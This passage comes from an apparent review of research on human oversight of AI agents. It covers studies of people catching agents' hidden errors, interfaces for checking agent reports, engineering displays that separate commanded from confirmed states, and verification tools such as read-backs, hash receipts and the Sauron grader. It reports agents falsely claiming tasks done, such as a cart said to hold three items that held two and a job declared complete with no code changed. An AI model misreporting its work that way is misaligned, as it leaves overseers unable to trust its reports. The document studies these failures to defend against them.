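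The agent's code was correct in two of the six jobs. In another two it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the tests but contained a defect. One function, for example, had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

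Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. In the first round of three jobs, it was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for the others.

The code passed the tests whether it was correct or had a hidden defect, so a pass was no evidence that these defects were absent. Its likelihood ratio was 1, like that of the command-driven valve light. Some participants still treated a pass as proof. One recalled running her own test cases and the required tests, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

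However, few participants relied only on the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to trace how far each person got with each hidden defect.

| How far the participant got | Hidden defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not in a way that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
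| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of the misses. The most common problem was that the check could not have revealed the defect. People reran the example supplied with the job, which contained no refund, or asked the agent to check its own code, which gave only another reported state. In five cases the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant, as when some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in.

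The 39% success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged two back-to-back classes into a single booking. More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

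### Signs of a careful check

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on jobs where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on jobs where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that those who missed the defect would have found it by spending longer. But the successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Software that measured attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful reviewers as idle.

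Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the people who found a defect from those who missed it. Participants' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, out of five, for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

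A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In interviews that preceded the experiment, one person said an AI system had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous job had visibly failed the tests. When one correct job came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive rather than conclusive.

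In Berlin, by contrast, students who had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis checked more thoroughly for the next two hours. One possible reason is that the Berlin students learned from the failure to doubt a diagnosis that looked normal. In the programming study, the tests flagged the visible failure, so participants might have concluded that the tests would catch the next one too.

Participants improved after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but more of their checks suited the task, and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed between rounds, even though they had just learned that code they had been sure of was wrong.

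### Three items in the log, two in the cart

Programmers can run the code an agent writes, but someone who sends an agent to use a website may have only the agent's account of what it did and any screenshots the software keeps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of such accounts, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program whose agent operates a web browser. Its screen shows a written log of the agent's plan and actions next to a live view of the browser.

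In the first study, participants ran several jobs at once, as they might at work. One job was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The log was a reported state, and the confirmed state was available in another panel of the same window. Counting the items in the cart would have been enough to catch the mistake. This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza job, so it shows that people can make this mistake but not how often they do.

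The other jobs went worse. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

Participants did not always investigate the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the result anyway. Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and return when it had finished, but they then had a long, repetitive log to read. A full log contains the information needed to find an error, but few people will read it all, and a short summary may omit the step that went wrong.

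### What to show instead of the log

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter presentations. They made these by hand from the logs of finished jobs, and each was linked to screenshots:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* summary was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
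- The *specification* listed the requirements of the job, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made along the way.

Participants saw the agent's answer and one of these summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
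| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest, and the flowchart was the worst at revealing errors. Each summary was tested on a different set of three jobs, so the jobs may explain some of the difference. But the flowchart is also suspect because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart will look fine even if the agent goes to the right website, takes sensible steps and then copies the wrong price.

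The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to highlighted passages in the full log and to annotated screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished jobs, half with the new interface and half with the original log. Half of the answers they judged were wrong.

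Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the original log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. Going by their published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The gain came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the original log.

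The new interface also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in these answers was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the original log. Each interface had only 11 such cases, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The green ticks may have contributed to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set them from the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The tick showed only what the trace reported, though many people would probably take it as a sign that somebody had checked. One participant complained that with the check mark the system seemed "100% confident". The researchers also suspect the ticks, but the new interface differed from the old one in so many ways that they can't isolate the ticks' effect.

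*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a program of the same name that shows users the actual web pages an agent relied on for its answer. The program uses a language model to pick out these pages, opens them live with the agent's searches and filters applied, and highlights the important parts. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, a user could see the wrong location in the search box, correct it there and get new results.

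Fourteen participants each checked eight of an agent's answers, four of which were wrong, and submitted what they thought was the right answer. They checked half of the answers with HANSEL and half with an interface that showed the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces also included the step-by-step log. When participants submitted the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They also found the work easier with HANSEL. They were right 82% of the time with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it.

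Live pages have an advantage over a tick because they can show that the agent's report is wrong. The apartment site would show Highland Park in its search box whatever the agent had reported. But a language model decides which pages the user sees. On a set of 96 jobs, it found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, so a user who looked only at its selection would sometimes miss a relevant page. Some participants also checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right.

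HANSEL can make missing evidence easy to see. When an agent answered a question about a museum and a nearby bar from prior knowledge, without visiting a page that supported the answer, there was no evidence page to show. Users should notice the missing evidence more easily from an empty panel than from a fluent paragraph about the bar, although the experiment did not test this.

### Evidence and verdicts

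Both new interfaces showed evidence alongside signs that the agent had done its job. Two larger studies separated these kinds of information by showing some people only evidence and others an AI system's conclusion.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, written its reasoning and given a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They showed different groups of workers different parts of the checker's output and compared these groups with workers who had no help.

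The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time. Workers who saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, did better than unaided workers when the checker was right (79% compared with 71%) and about as well when it was wrong (64% compared with 62%).

Workers who saw the verdict with the reasoning judged up to 86% of sentences correctly when the checker was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. A wrong verdict shown with a confidence score, but without reasoning or evidence, also made workers less accurate. The interface had warned workers that the verdict could be incorrect.

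When the checker was wrong, workers who saw only its verdict did somewhat worse than unaided workers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The strongest evidence is therefore against verdicts shown with something that makes them more persuasive. Removing the verdict is not enough to make an aid useful. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

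Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared evidence and explanations in a similar task with 162 people. An AI system had extracted answers from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what threatened the animal. The researchers replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third read an explanation written by a language model.

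| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

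The calculated rows are derived from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. People who read explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but they hardly ever rejected a right one, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations would be the worst of the three choices in a job where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary second look, though someone who looked only at overall accuracy might choose them because they saved the most time.

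The experiment may exaggerate the danger of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had asked this AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. A model asked to look for errors would probably have misled people less. But the setup resembles a user asking an agent to explain why its own answer is right.

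Short passages have drawbacks too. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with the explanation. They may also have been more accurate than those with three paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who had only the paragraphs accepted too few answers, perhaps because they became suspicious when a passage didn't contain the whole answer.

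The AI checker's verdict is also useful information on a typical sentence. Across all 1,918 sentences in Jain and colleagues' collection, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help. The most accurate method, which was right 91.3% of the time, accepted the checker's verdict when it was confident and sent the rest to several workers, who saw only the evidence. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences. The case against showing verdicts is strongest when the checker is uncertain, which is also when a company would most want a person to examine the sentence.

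Even evidence may stop helping as people gain experience. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full collection rose to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, the checker's evidence no longer improved the workers' results, and its full output, which included a verdict and confidence, made them worse. A company that tests an interface on newcomers could therefore misjudge how well it works for regular reviewers.

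### Confidence without accuracy

As with the programmers, people's confidence in two other studies was a poor guide to whether they would catch an error. With HANSEL, confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 without a clear gain in accuracy. In Irons and colleagues' study, confidence was the same in every group, although people given the AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others.

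A likely reason is that people feel sure when they have seen support for an answer, and a wrong answer can have plenty of support. The agent that searched Highland Park had found a real apartment with a real price and had sorted the results correctly. Checking any of these would reassure a user, but only checking the location would reveal the mistake. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies similarly confirmed the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere.

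A designer who asks users which interface makes them feel more confident may therefore choose one that doesn't help them catch more errors. Planting errors is a better test, but it needs more participants than most of these studies had. HANSEL's participants worked on only 28 wrong answers with each interface. If live pages raised the share of errors people correct from 61% to 68%, a study of this size would probably not detect it. The accuracy findings are therefore stronger evidence against a very large improvement than against a modest one.

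The experiments also differ from ordinary use in ways that could affect how often people check. Participants in the HANSEL study knew that their job was to submit correct answers, and a researcher was present throughout. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, several people did the task themselves in the browser, and some participants admitted that they would not make that effort in everyday life. But one of the programmers said they had checked less than they would have if the stakes had been high, because the tasks felt unimportant.

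### Answers to questions and states of systems

Most of this evidence concerns answers to questions. Jain and colleagues tested factual sentences, and Irons and colleagues tested answers taken from articles. Zhang and colleagues tested answers found on the web, as did the second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The programming experiment is closer to a test of system states, because participants could run the code and see what it did, but they had to work out which inputs to try. The shopping cart is the only clear case of a person believing a false report that an action had changed a system, and it is a single observation.

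A state is often easier to check than an answer. A user verifying that an apartment is the cheapest in Detroit has to consider the search, the filters and perhaps other websites, but she can verify that a cart holds three items just by looking in it. People might therefore catch more false reports of actions than these studies suggest, if the interface takes them to the right place. But they might look less often, because a message like "added to cart" seems to leave little room for error.

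None of the five studies tested a mark that distinguishes confirmed states from those that were only reported. The coloured icons in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface come closest, because a yellow question mark meant that something was unknown. But a green tick could be based only on the agent's own trace, and no group used the interface without the icons.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same agent reports and marking for only one group whether each state had been confirmed. Some reports would have to be false, and some "confirmed" marks would have to rest on a check of the wrong thing, such as a health check run on the old version of a service. The researchers could then count how often people looked further when a state was unconfirmed, and see whether a "confirmed" mark stopped them from noticing that the check applied to something else.

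## Displays that already separate assumed from confirmed states

Engineers in several fields already build displays that mark whether a machine has confirmed a state. The mark may be a position light, a code beside a number, an underlined letter or a different kind of button.

### Relief valves after Three Mile Island

Seventeen days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants with Westinghouse reactors to immediately write procedures for recognizing an open relief valve with the instruments they already had. The order, *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), listed signs such as the temperature of the pipe behind the valve, the valve's position indication, and the temperature or pressure in the tank that collects the steam. If the valve was stuck open after the pressure had fallen below the point where it should close, operators had to shut the block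 valve by hand.

Plants also had to tell their staff not to base a decision on a single indication when another could confirm it. They could do this immediately without new equipment, but operators had to combine the indications themselves. The bulletin lists a position indication alongside a pipe temperature but doesn't address what drives the position indication. In a plant wired like Three Mile Island, an operator who checked both would have had only the temperature as evidence of the valve's actual position, because the light showed only what the valve had been commanded to do.

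The lasting remedy was a better indicator. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, Item II.D.3 of the action plan that followed the accident called on all operating plants and licence applicants to show the position of these valves in the control room. NUREG-0737, which set out the detailed requirements, accepted either a device that detects the valve's position or a reliable sign of flow in the discharge pipe. The operator still sees "open" or "closed", but the indication can now differ from the command sent to the valve.

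A position sensor can also fail. In *TMI-2 Lessons Learned (Generic Letter 80-61)* (1980), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the valve indication as only "a diagnostic aid to the operator", since it triggers no automatic action, but still asked plants to keep it working and test it periodically. The US Department of Energy went further in a 1993 standard on independent verification, warning that a fault in the sensor, the wiring or the display can make a valve's position light wrong, and that some such faults had gone unnoticed for a long time. Workers verifying a valve's position were therefore supposed to go to the valve, and to rely on a remote light only if radiation or another hazard kept them away.

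Three Mile Island had also lacked an instrument to measure the water over the core, so in NUREG-0737 the NRC asked for an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret" indication that the core was not getting enough cooling. The indication had to respond both when the water was boiling away quietly and when the pumps were circulating a mixture of steam and water, but not to anything unrelated. Together, these requirements call for a high likelihood ratio, meaning that the indication should be much more likely to appear when cooling is inadequate than when it is adequate.

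A display can show a confirmed state only if there is a way to measure it, and the equipment for this was not ready. NRC staff concluded that most plants could not meet the original deadline of January 1981 because of problems with buying and developing the instruments, and they gave plants another year. They also refused to accept the proposed measurement methods until the development work was complete.

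### Quality flags and breaker positions on the power grid

A grid control room receives thousands of values from distant substations. Widely used communication standards, such as IEC 60870-5-104, let the sender attach quality flags to each value. "Invalid" means the equipment detected a problem with the source. "Not topical", or not current, means the latest update failed or is overdue. "Substituted" means a person or a program entered the value in place of a measurement.

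If a substation stops responding, its last reading of, say, 412 amps can stay on the operator's screen as a clue to what was happening, but it no longer looks like a live measurement. Depending on the control room's software, the number might turn grey or have a letter beside it.

A circuit breaker, the large switch that connects or disconnects a line, has two small contacts that each report one bit about its position. One contact closes when the breaker is fully open, and the other closes when the breaker is fully closed.

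| Contact for "open" | Contact for "closed" | Position shown |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Open |
| Off | On | Closed |
| Off | Off | In between |
| On | On | Faulty |

A moving breaker is "in between" only briefly, so the software may wait a moment before showing that state. If the signal persists, the breaker may have stuck halfway or a wire may have broken. With a single contact for "closed", a broken wire would look the same as an open breaker. The second contact makes many such faults visible because the two signals then contradict each other.

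Two contacts on one linkage can still fail together, because if the linkage comes loose from the breaker, both can indicate the same wrong position. An operator who doubts them can check the current in the line, which a separate instrument measures. If the breaker reads "open" while the line reads 400 amps, one of the readings is wrong.

Flags help only if the next program in the chain reads them. The Royal Majesty's satellite receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for the mark. Flags on individual values would probably not have helped the Ohio operators in 2003 either, because the alarm program had stopped while most of their measurements were still valid.

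### Letters that appear before the server answers

People usually type commands to a remote computer through a program called SSH, which shows each letter only after the server sends it back. On a slow mobile connection, the text lags half a second behind the typing. A replacement called Mosh predicts what the server will show and displays the letter immediately.

Mosh underlines a guessed letter if the server hasn't confirmed it within 100 milliseconds. When the server's version of the screen arrives, Mosh removes the underline or corrects the letter. According to Mosh's website, the underlining is there "so you won't be misled". By default, Mosh shows guesses only when the connection is slow or has faltered.

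Mosh also hides its guesses when there is little evidence that they are right. On each new line, it shows none until the server has confirmed one of them. One reason is that after the user presses Enter, the server may ask for a password and stop displaying what she types. A program that showed every letter immediately would put the password on the screen.

Winstein and Balakrishnan (2012) tested Mosh with recordings from six users, covering about 40 hours of work and 9,986 keystrokes. They replayed the recordings over a 3G connection with a round-trip time of about half a second.

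| Time until a keystroke's effect appeared | SSH | Mosh |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 503 ms | 5 ms |
| Mean | 515 ms | 173 ms |

Mosh showed the effect of about 70% of keystrokes immediately. Many of the others were commands whose result it can't guess, such as moving to the next email. According to Winstein and Balakrishnan, Mosh displayed a wrong guess 0.9% of the time and removed each wrong guess within one round trip to the server. Some of these errors occurred in programs where a typed letter overwrites the next one.

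The missing underline confirms very little, though. If the user types a command to delete a file, plain letters show that the server has displayed the command, not that the file is gone.

Mosh also deals with stale screens. Its two ends send each other a message at least every three seconds, and Mosh warns the user if the server has been silent for a while. An SSH user may not notice a lost connection until she types. Mosh's developers want the user to be able to assume, when there is no warning, that everything she did earlier went through. This is reasonable because a lost connection triggers a warning, unlike the alarm program's failure in Ohio.

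### Buttons for devices that cannot answer

Some household devices can't report their state. A television that takes infrared commands sends nothing back, so the program controlling it can't detect whether the set was unplugged or something blocked the beam. The program instead displays a state based on the last command it sent, which Home Assistant's *Classifying the Internet of Things* (2016) calls an "assumed state". The displayed state is wrong if a command fails or if someone changes the set's state with the ordinary remote control.

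Home Assistant normally shows a switch as a toggle, whose position indicates "on" or "off". For an assumed state, it shows two buttons with lightning-bolt icons, as a user named Stefan describes in *How to add a Switch with two Flash Buttons*. The two buttons also save a step when the assumed state is wrong. If the program wrongly lists a television as on, a toggle offers only "off", so a user has to press it twice to turn the television on. With two buttons, she can send "on" directly.

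But a developer has to tell the software that a state is assumed. In Home Assistant's developer guide *Entity*, the default setting treats a state as not assumed. The guide's opening example is a switch that records itself as "on" as soon as it receives the command and leaves this setting at its default. The example is only meant to show the minimum code, but a developer who copied it for an infrared device would give users an ordinary toggle that shows only the last command.

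Similarly, Stefan had no way of finding out whether his projector was on, so he permanently set its state to "true", and Home Assistant displayed a normal switch. Another user told him which setting would bring up the two buttons. Home Assistant's *State and state object* explains that the assumed-state label is present only when the state is an assumption. A missing label can therefore mean either that the program read the state from the device or that nobody declared the assumption.

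Users can also remove the mark. In a forum thread titled *Assumed_state*, someone with five switches on a remote-control unit wanted toggles instead of the paired buttons and set the label to "false" for all five, which worked for four of them. This changed only the display and gave Home Assistant no new way to read the devices.

Among devices that can report their state, Home Assistant's preferred kind returns its new state after carrying out each command. Other devices send an update separately, and the program has to assume that an update arriving soon after a command resulted from it. Others report only when the program requests their state, so the programmer must decide how often to send requests and how long to wait before treating the command as failed. With either of these last two kinds, somebody else may have changed the state. If a woman taps "on" in the app just as her son presses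 the wall switch, a reading of "on" confirms that the light is on but not that her command worked.

A longer example in the developers' guide marks a device as unavailable when an attempt to read it fails, so the old state does not stay on the screen. Home Assistant's *Working with states* explains that "unknown" is a separate label for something whose value the program doesn't currently know. A request for a device that doesn't exist also returns "unknown", so a misspelt name in a user's script can look like a missing reading.

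### Two records for one program

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, records the state the user asked for in the *spec* and the state the system observed in a separate record, the *status*. If an engineer asks for three copies of a web service, the spec changes to three immediately, but the standard listing might show "2/3" until the third copy is ready. Software called a controller repeatedly compares the spec with the status and starts or stops copies until they match.

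Kubernetes keeps the state an engineer requests (the spec) separate from the state it reports (the status), so she never sees her own request presented as the result. The status can still lag behind the request, so for many kinds of object Kubernetes numbers each version of the spec and records in the status which version the controller last dealt with. If the spec is at version 8 and the status refers to version 7, the status describes an older request. A similar version number beside the health result would have helped the developer whose agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" while the old version was still running.

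A condition in Kubernetes can be true, false or unknown. If a computer stops sending signals, Kubernetes changes that computer's "ready" condition to unknown after a short wait.

A service's developers write the test that determines whether a copy is "ready". If they write none, Kubernetes counts a copy as ready once it is running. A service that starts normally but can't reach its database might then appear as "3/3". Recording commands and observations separately helps people tell them apart, but it can't ensure that the observations are reliable.

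### What the marks cost and whether people use them

| System | Equipment | Wait for confirmation | Addition to the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Position or flow sensor, with regular tests | Very short | Little, if it replaces the old light |
| Power grid | Second contact for each breaker, flags in the data | The time the breaker takes to move | Extra symbols or colours |
| Mosh | None | One round trip, about half a second in the test | An underline on late letters |
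| Home Assistant | None to mark an assumption, a better device to remove it | Up to the next reading, if the device must be asked | A second button |
| Kubernetes | None beyond its own monitoring | Until the new copies are ready | A second number |

Marking a state as unconfirmed takes little work, because the software only has to show that it has received no confirmation. Confirming the state can require a new sensor, and in one reactor it required instruments that nobody had finished developing. A designer who can't afford the sensor can usually still mark the state as unconfirmed.

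Separating assumed from confirmed states need not delay the user much either. Mosh shows its prediction immediately and the confirmation later, so the user can keep typing. This suits actions that are easy to undo. A wrong letter disappears within a second, but an operator who acts on an unconfirmed valve position may not be able to undo the action.

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) warn that too many signals can hide the ones that matter. For simple, predictable situations, they generally favour icons that appear only under certain conditions, and for complex, uncertain ones, displays that are always present. Mosh's underline and Home Assistant's paired buttons follow the first approach. With this approach, a user who sees no mark may assume that the state is confirmed, even if the marking has failed.

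There is much less evidence on whether these marks change what people believe. Winstein and Balakrishnan replayed recordings, so their figures show that Mosh is fast and usually predicts correctly, but they don't show whether typists notice or understand the underline. The NRC's documents set requirements for plants and report no experiment with operators. Jalaeian and colleagues had thirteen practitioners apply their guidelines to two technologies each and comment on them, which tests whether designers can use the guidelines, not whether a display's users catch more errors. The two forum posts about Home Assistant show that people notice the paired buttons. One user wanted them because he couldn't tell whether his projector was on, and the other wanted to remove them.

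### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing loan applicants. An agent that books flights or edits code would not usually count as high-risk.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, and spot anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and says overseers should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Warnings about this tendency had little effect in the Berlin experiments.

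The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires confirmation in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. At least two competent people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. They check the system's conclusion about a person. Nothing in the article requires a display to show whether a state came from a command, from the system's own report or from a reading taken afterwards. A regulator could argue that nobody can properly monitor a system whose screen mixes the three. But a maker could claim to comply by providing a clear interface, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, even if the status light only repeats the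 command.

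## Designs that tie an agent's status report to the system's own record

An AI agent writes its own status report, and nothing forces the report to match the actual state of the system it worked on. Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed agent research up to August 2026 in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They count an agent's success as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can establish it. They found the evidence that agents can act in more places more convincing than the evidence that anyone can independently check the results. Several designs from 2026 try to provide such a check.

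### Asking the system that holds the state

The simplest design is a read-back. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends verifying an agent's claim by observing the system that owns the state. If an agent claims to have changed a cloud service's settings, a program should fetch the settings from that service. If the agent claims that a web form now rejects invalid entries, the program should submit one and check whether the form rejects it.

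Jarmak retells a practitioner's account of an agent that took over an unfinished programming job. Most items on the task list were already ticked, and the project folder contained no half-finished edits. The agent ticked the remaining items and declared the job complete, but neither it nor its predecessor had changed any code. The ticks and the tidy folder came from the same failed attempt, so neither independently confirmed the other. Comparing the code with the version from before the first attempt would have exposed the problem. Jarmak therefore wants the software to record each attempt's starting version, commands, tests and final version. An agent that resumes a job should compare those records with the actual code before relying on a task list.

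A lost reply is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent requests a payment and the connection drops before the answer arrives. The payment may have gone through, so repeating the request could pay twice. Jarmak's solution is to give the request an identifier and store it before sending anything. A retry then carries the same identifier, so the payment service can recognise it and return the earlier result. If the service can't do this, somebody has to check whether the payment went through before the agent tries again.

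A separate program, rather than the agent, should read the system's state and put the result on the screen. If the agent reads the state and then describes it, the user still has only the agent's report, which can be wrong. The login agent in the controlled tests misdescribed a page it had just visited.

No controlled experiment has tested this practice on agents, and Jarmak's direct evidence is mainly incident reports. The argument for it is that a read-back can show that the agent's report is wrong, which a message that appears regardless of the outcome cannot do. In one set of tests that Jarmak cites, a model submitted its work as finished in every run, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

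### Binding a claim to a passage

A read-back produces evidence, but the user still has to know which sentence of a report that evidence supports. A *receipt* is a record that ties one of an agent's claims to the tool output or system record behind it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes EC-Agent, a system that produces receipts for claims based on documents.

The receipts use *hashes*. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a different one. Suppose an agent has read a contract and reports that the warranty lasts two years. The receipt is built up in four steps:

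1. The program records where the sentence stands in the agent's answer, by its first and last character, and calculates its hash.
2. It records which version of the contract the agent read, where the supporting passage stands, its exact words and its hash.
3. It calculates a hash of the agent's steps, in order, up to the answer.
4. It calculates a final hash from all of these together.

To check the receipt, another program extracts the sentence and the passage from the stored texts, recalculates the hashes and compares them. The check takes about half a millisecond and needs no language model.

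The final hash guards against combining genuine pieces that don't belong together, such as a real log and a real quotation from a different answer. Hu and colleagues made 1,280 such substitutions, and the full receipt revealed 1,275 of them. When they moved a claim from one answer to another, a citation with a separate log revealed 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the full receipt revealed 99%.

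A valid receipt shows that the agent made this claim and that this passage was in the source, but not that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues treat support as a separate question and tested several ways to answer it on 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged. A rule that only counted shared words accepted 32% of the unsupported claims. A rule that also checked for conflicts between the two texts accepted 7%, or 9% when the errors were of kinds it had not been adjusted for.

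Tool output is text too, so the same method could tie "refund issued" to a line that a payment service returned. But if that line reads "request accepted", the receipt would be valid even though the refund might not have been issued. The design also needs a step that looks for evidence in the right place and checks whether its meaning matches the claim.

### Choosing a check for each kind of claim

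*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a program that grades finished runs against a list of requirements, using the trace and the final state of the system.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that the report is up to date. In Sauron, a language model acting as an investigator searches the trace and the saved files with small queries and proposes claims about what it finds. Each claim comes with a type and an address where the evidence is. The type determines the check:

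- For an exact value, such as a savings goal of $20,000, an ordinary program compares the claim with the stored number.
- For an interpretation, such as the report's explanation of why spending was high, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage.
- If nothing exists at the address, Sauron rejects the claim and tells the investigator why.

The last component accepts a verdict on a requirement only if verified claims support it. In this example, the report listed the total spent at Amazon as $1,147, but the account data in the trace showed $1,832.48, so the report failed that requirement. Checking only the final state would have missed the error, because the report was saved correctly with the wrong total in it.

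Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean run and a version with a planted fault. They also gave the full trace to two other graders built on language models.

| Grader | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, with the trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf, with the trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |

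The difference was especially large where an agent's action had silently failed to change anything, the case closest to a stuck valve. Sauron flagged all 49 of these faults and none of the clean runs. The other two flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even though they had the trace. Like the language models that judged customer service runs, they seem to have had trouble comparing what an agent did with the system's state afterwards.

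These figures give the absence of a Sauron flag a likelihood ratio of about 33, compared with about 2.8 for the "done" messages in customer service. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and all the runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. A second test used 100 unaltered runs in which people had judged 2,586 requirements. Sauron's judgments differed from theirs on 65, usually because it had interpreted a requirement more strictly. Only three of the differences were about what the evidence showed.

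When Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron to see what each contributed, access to the trace mattered more than the separate check of each claim. Removing access to the trace lowered Sauron's score by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing the check lowered it by only 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40%.

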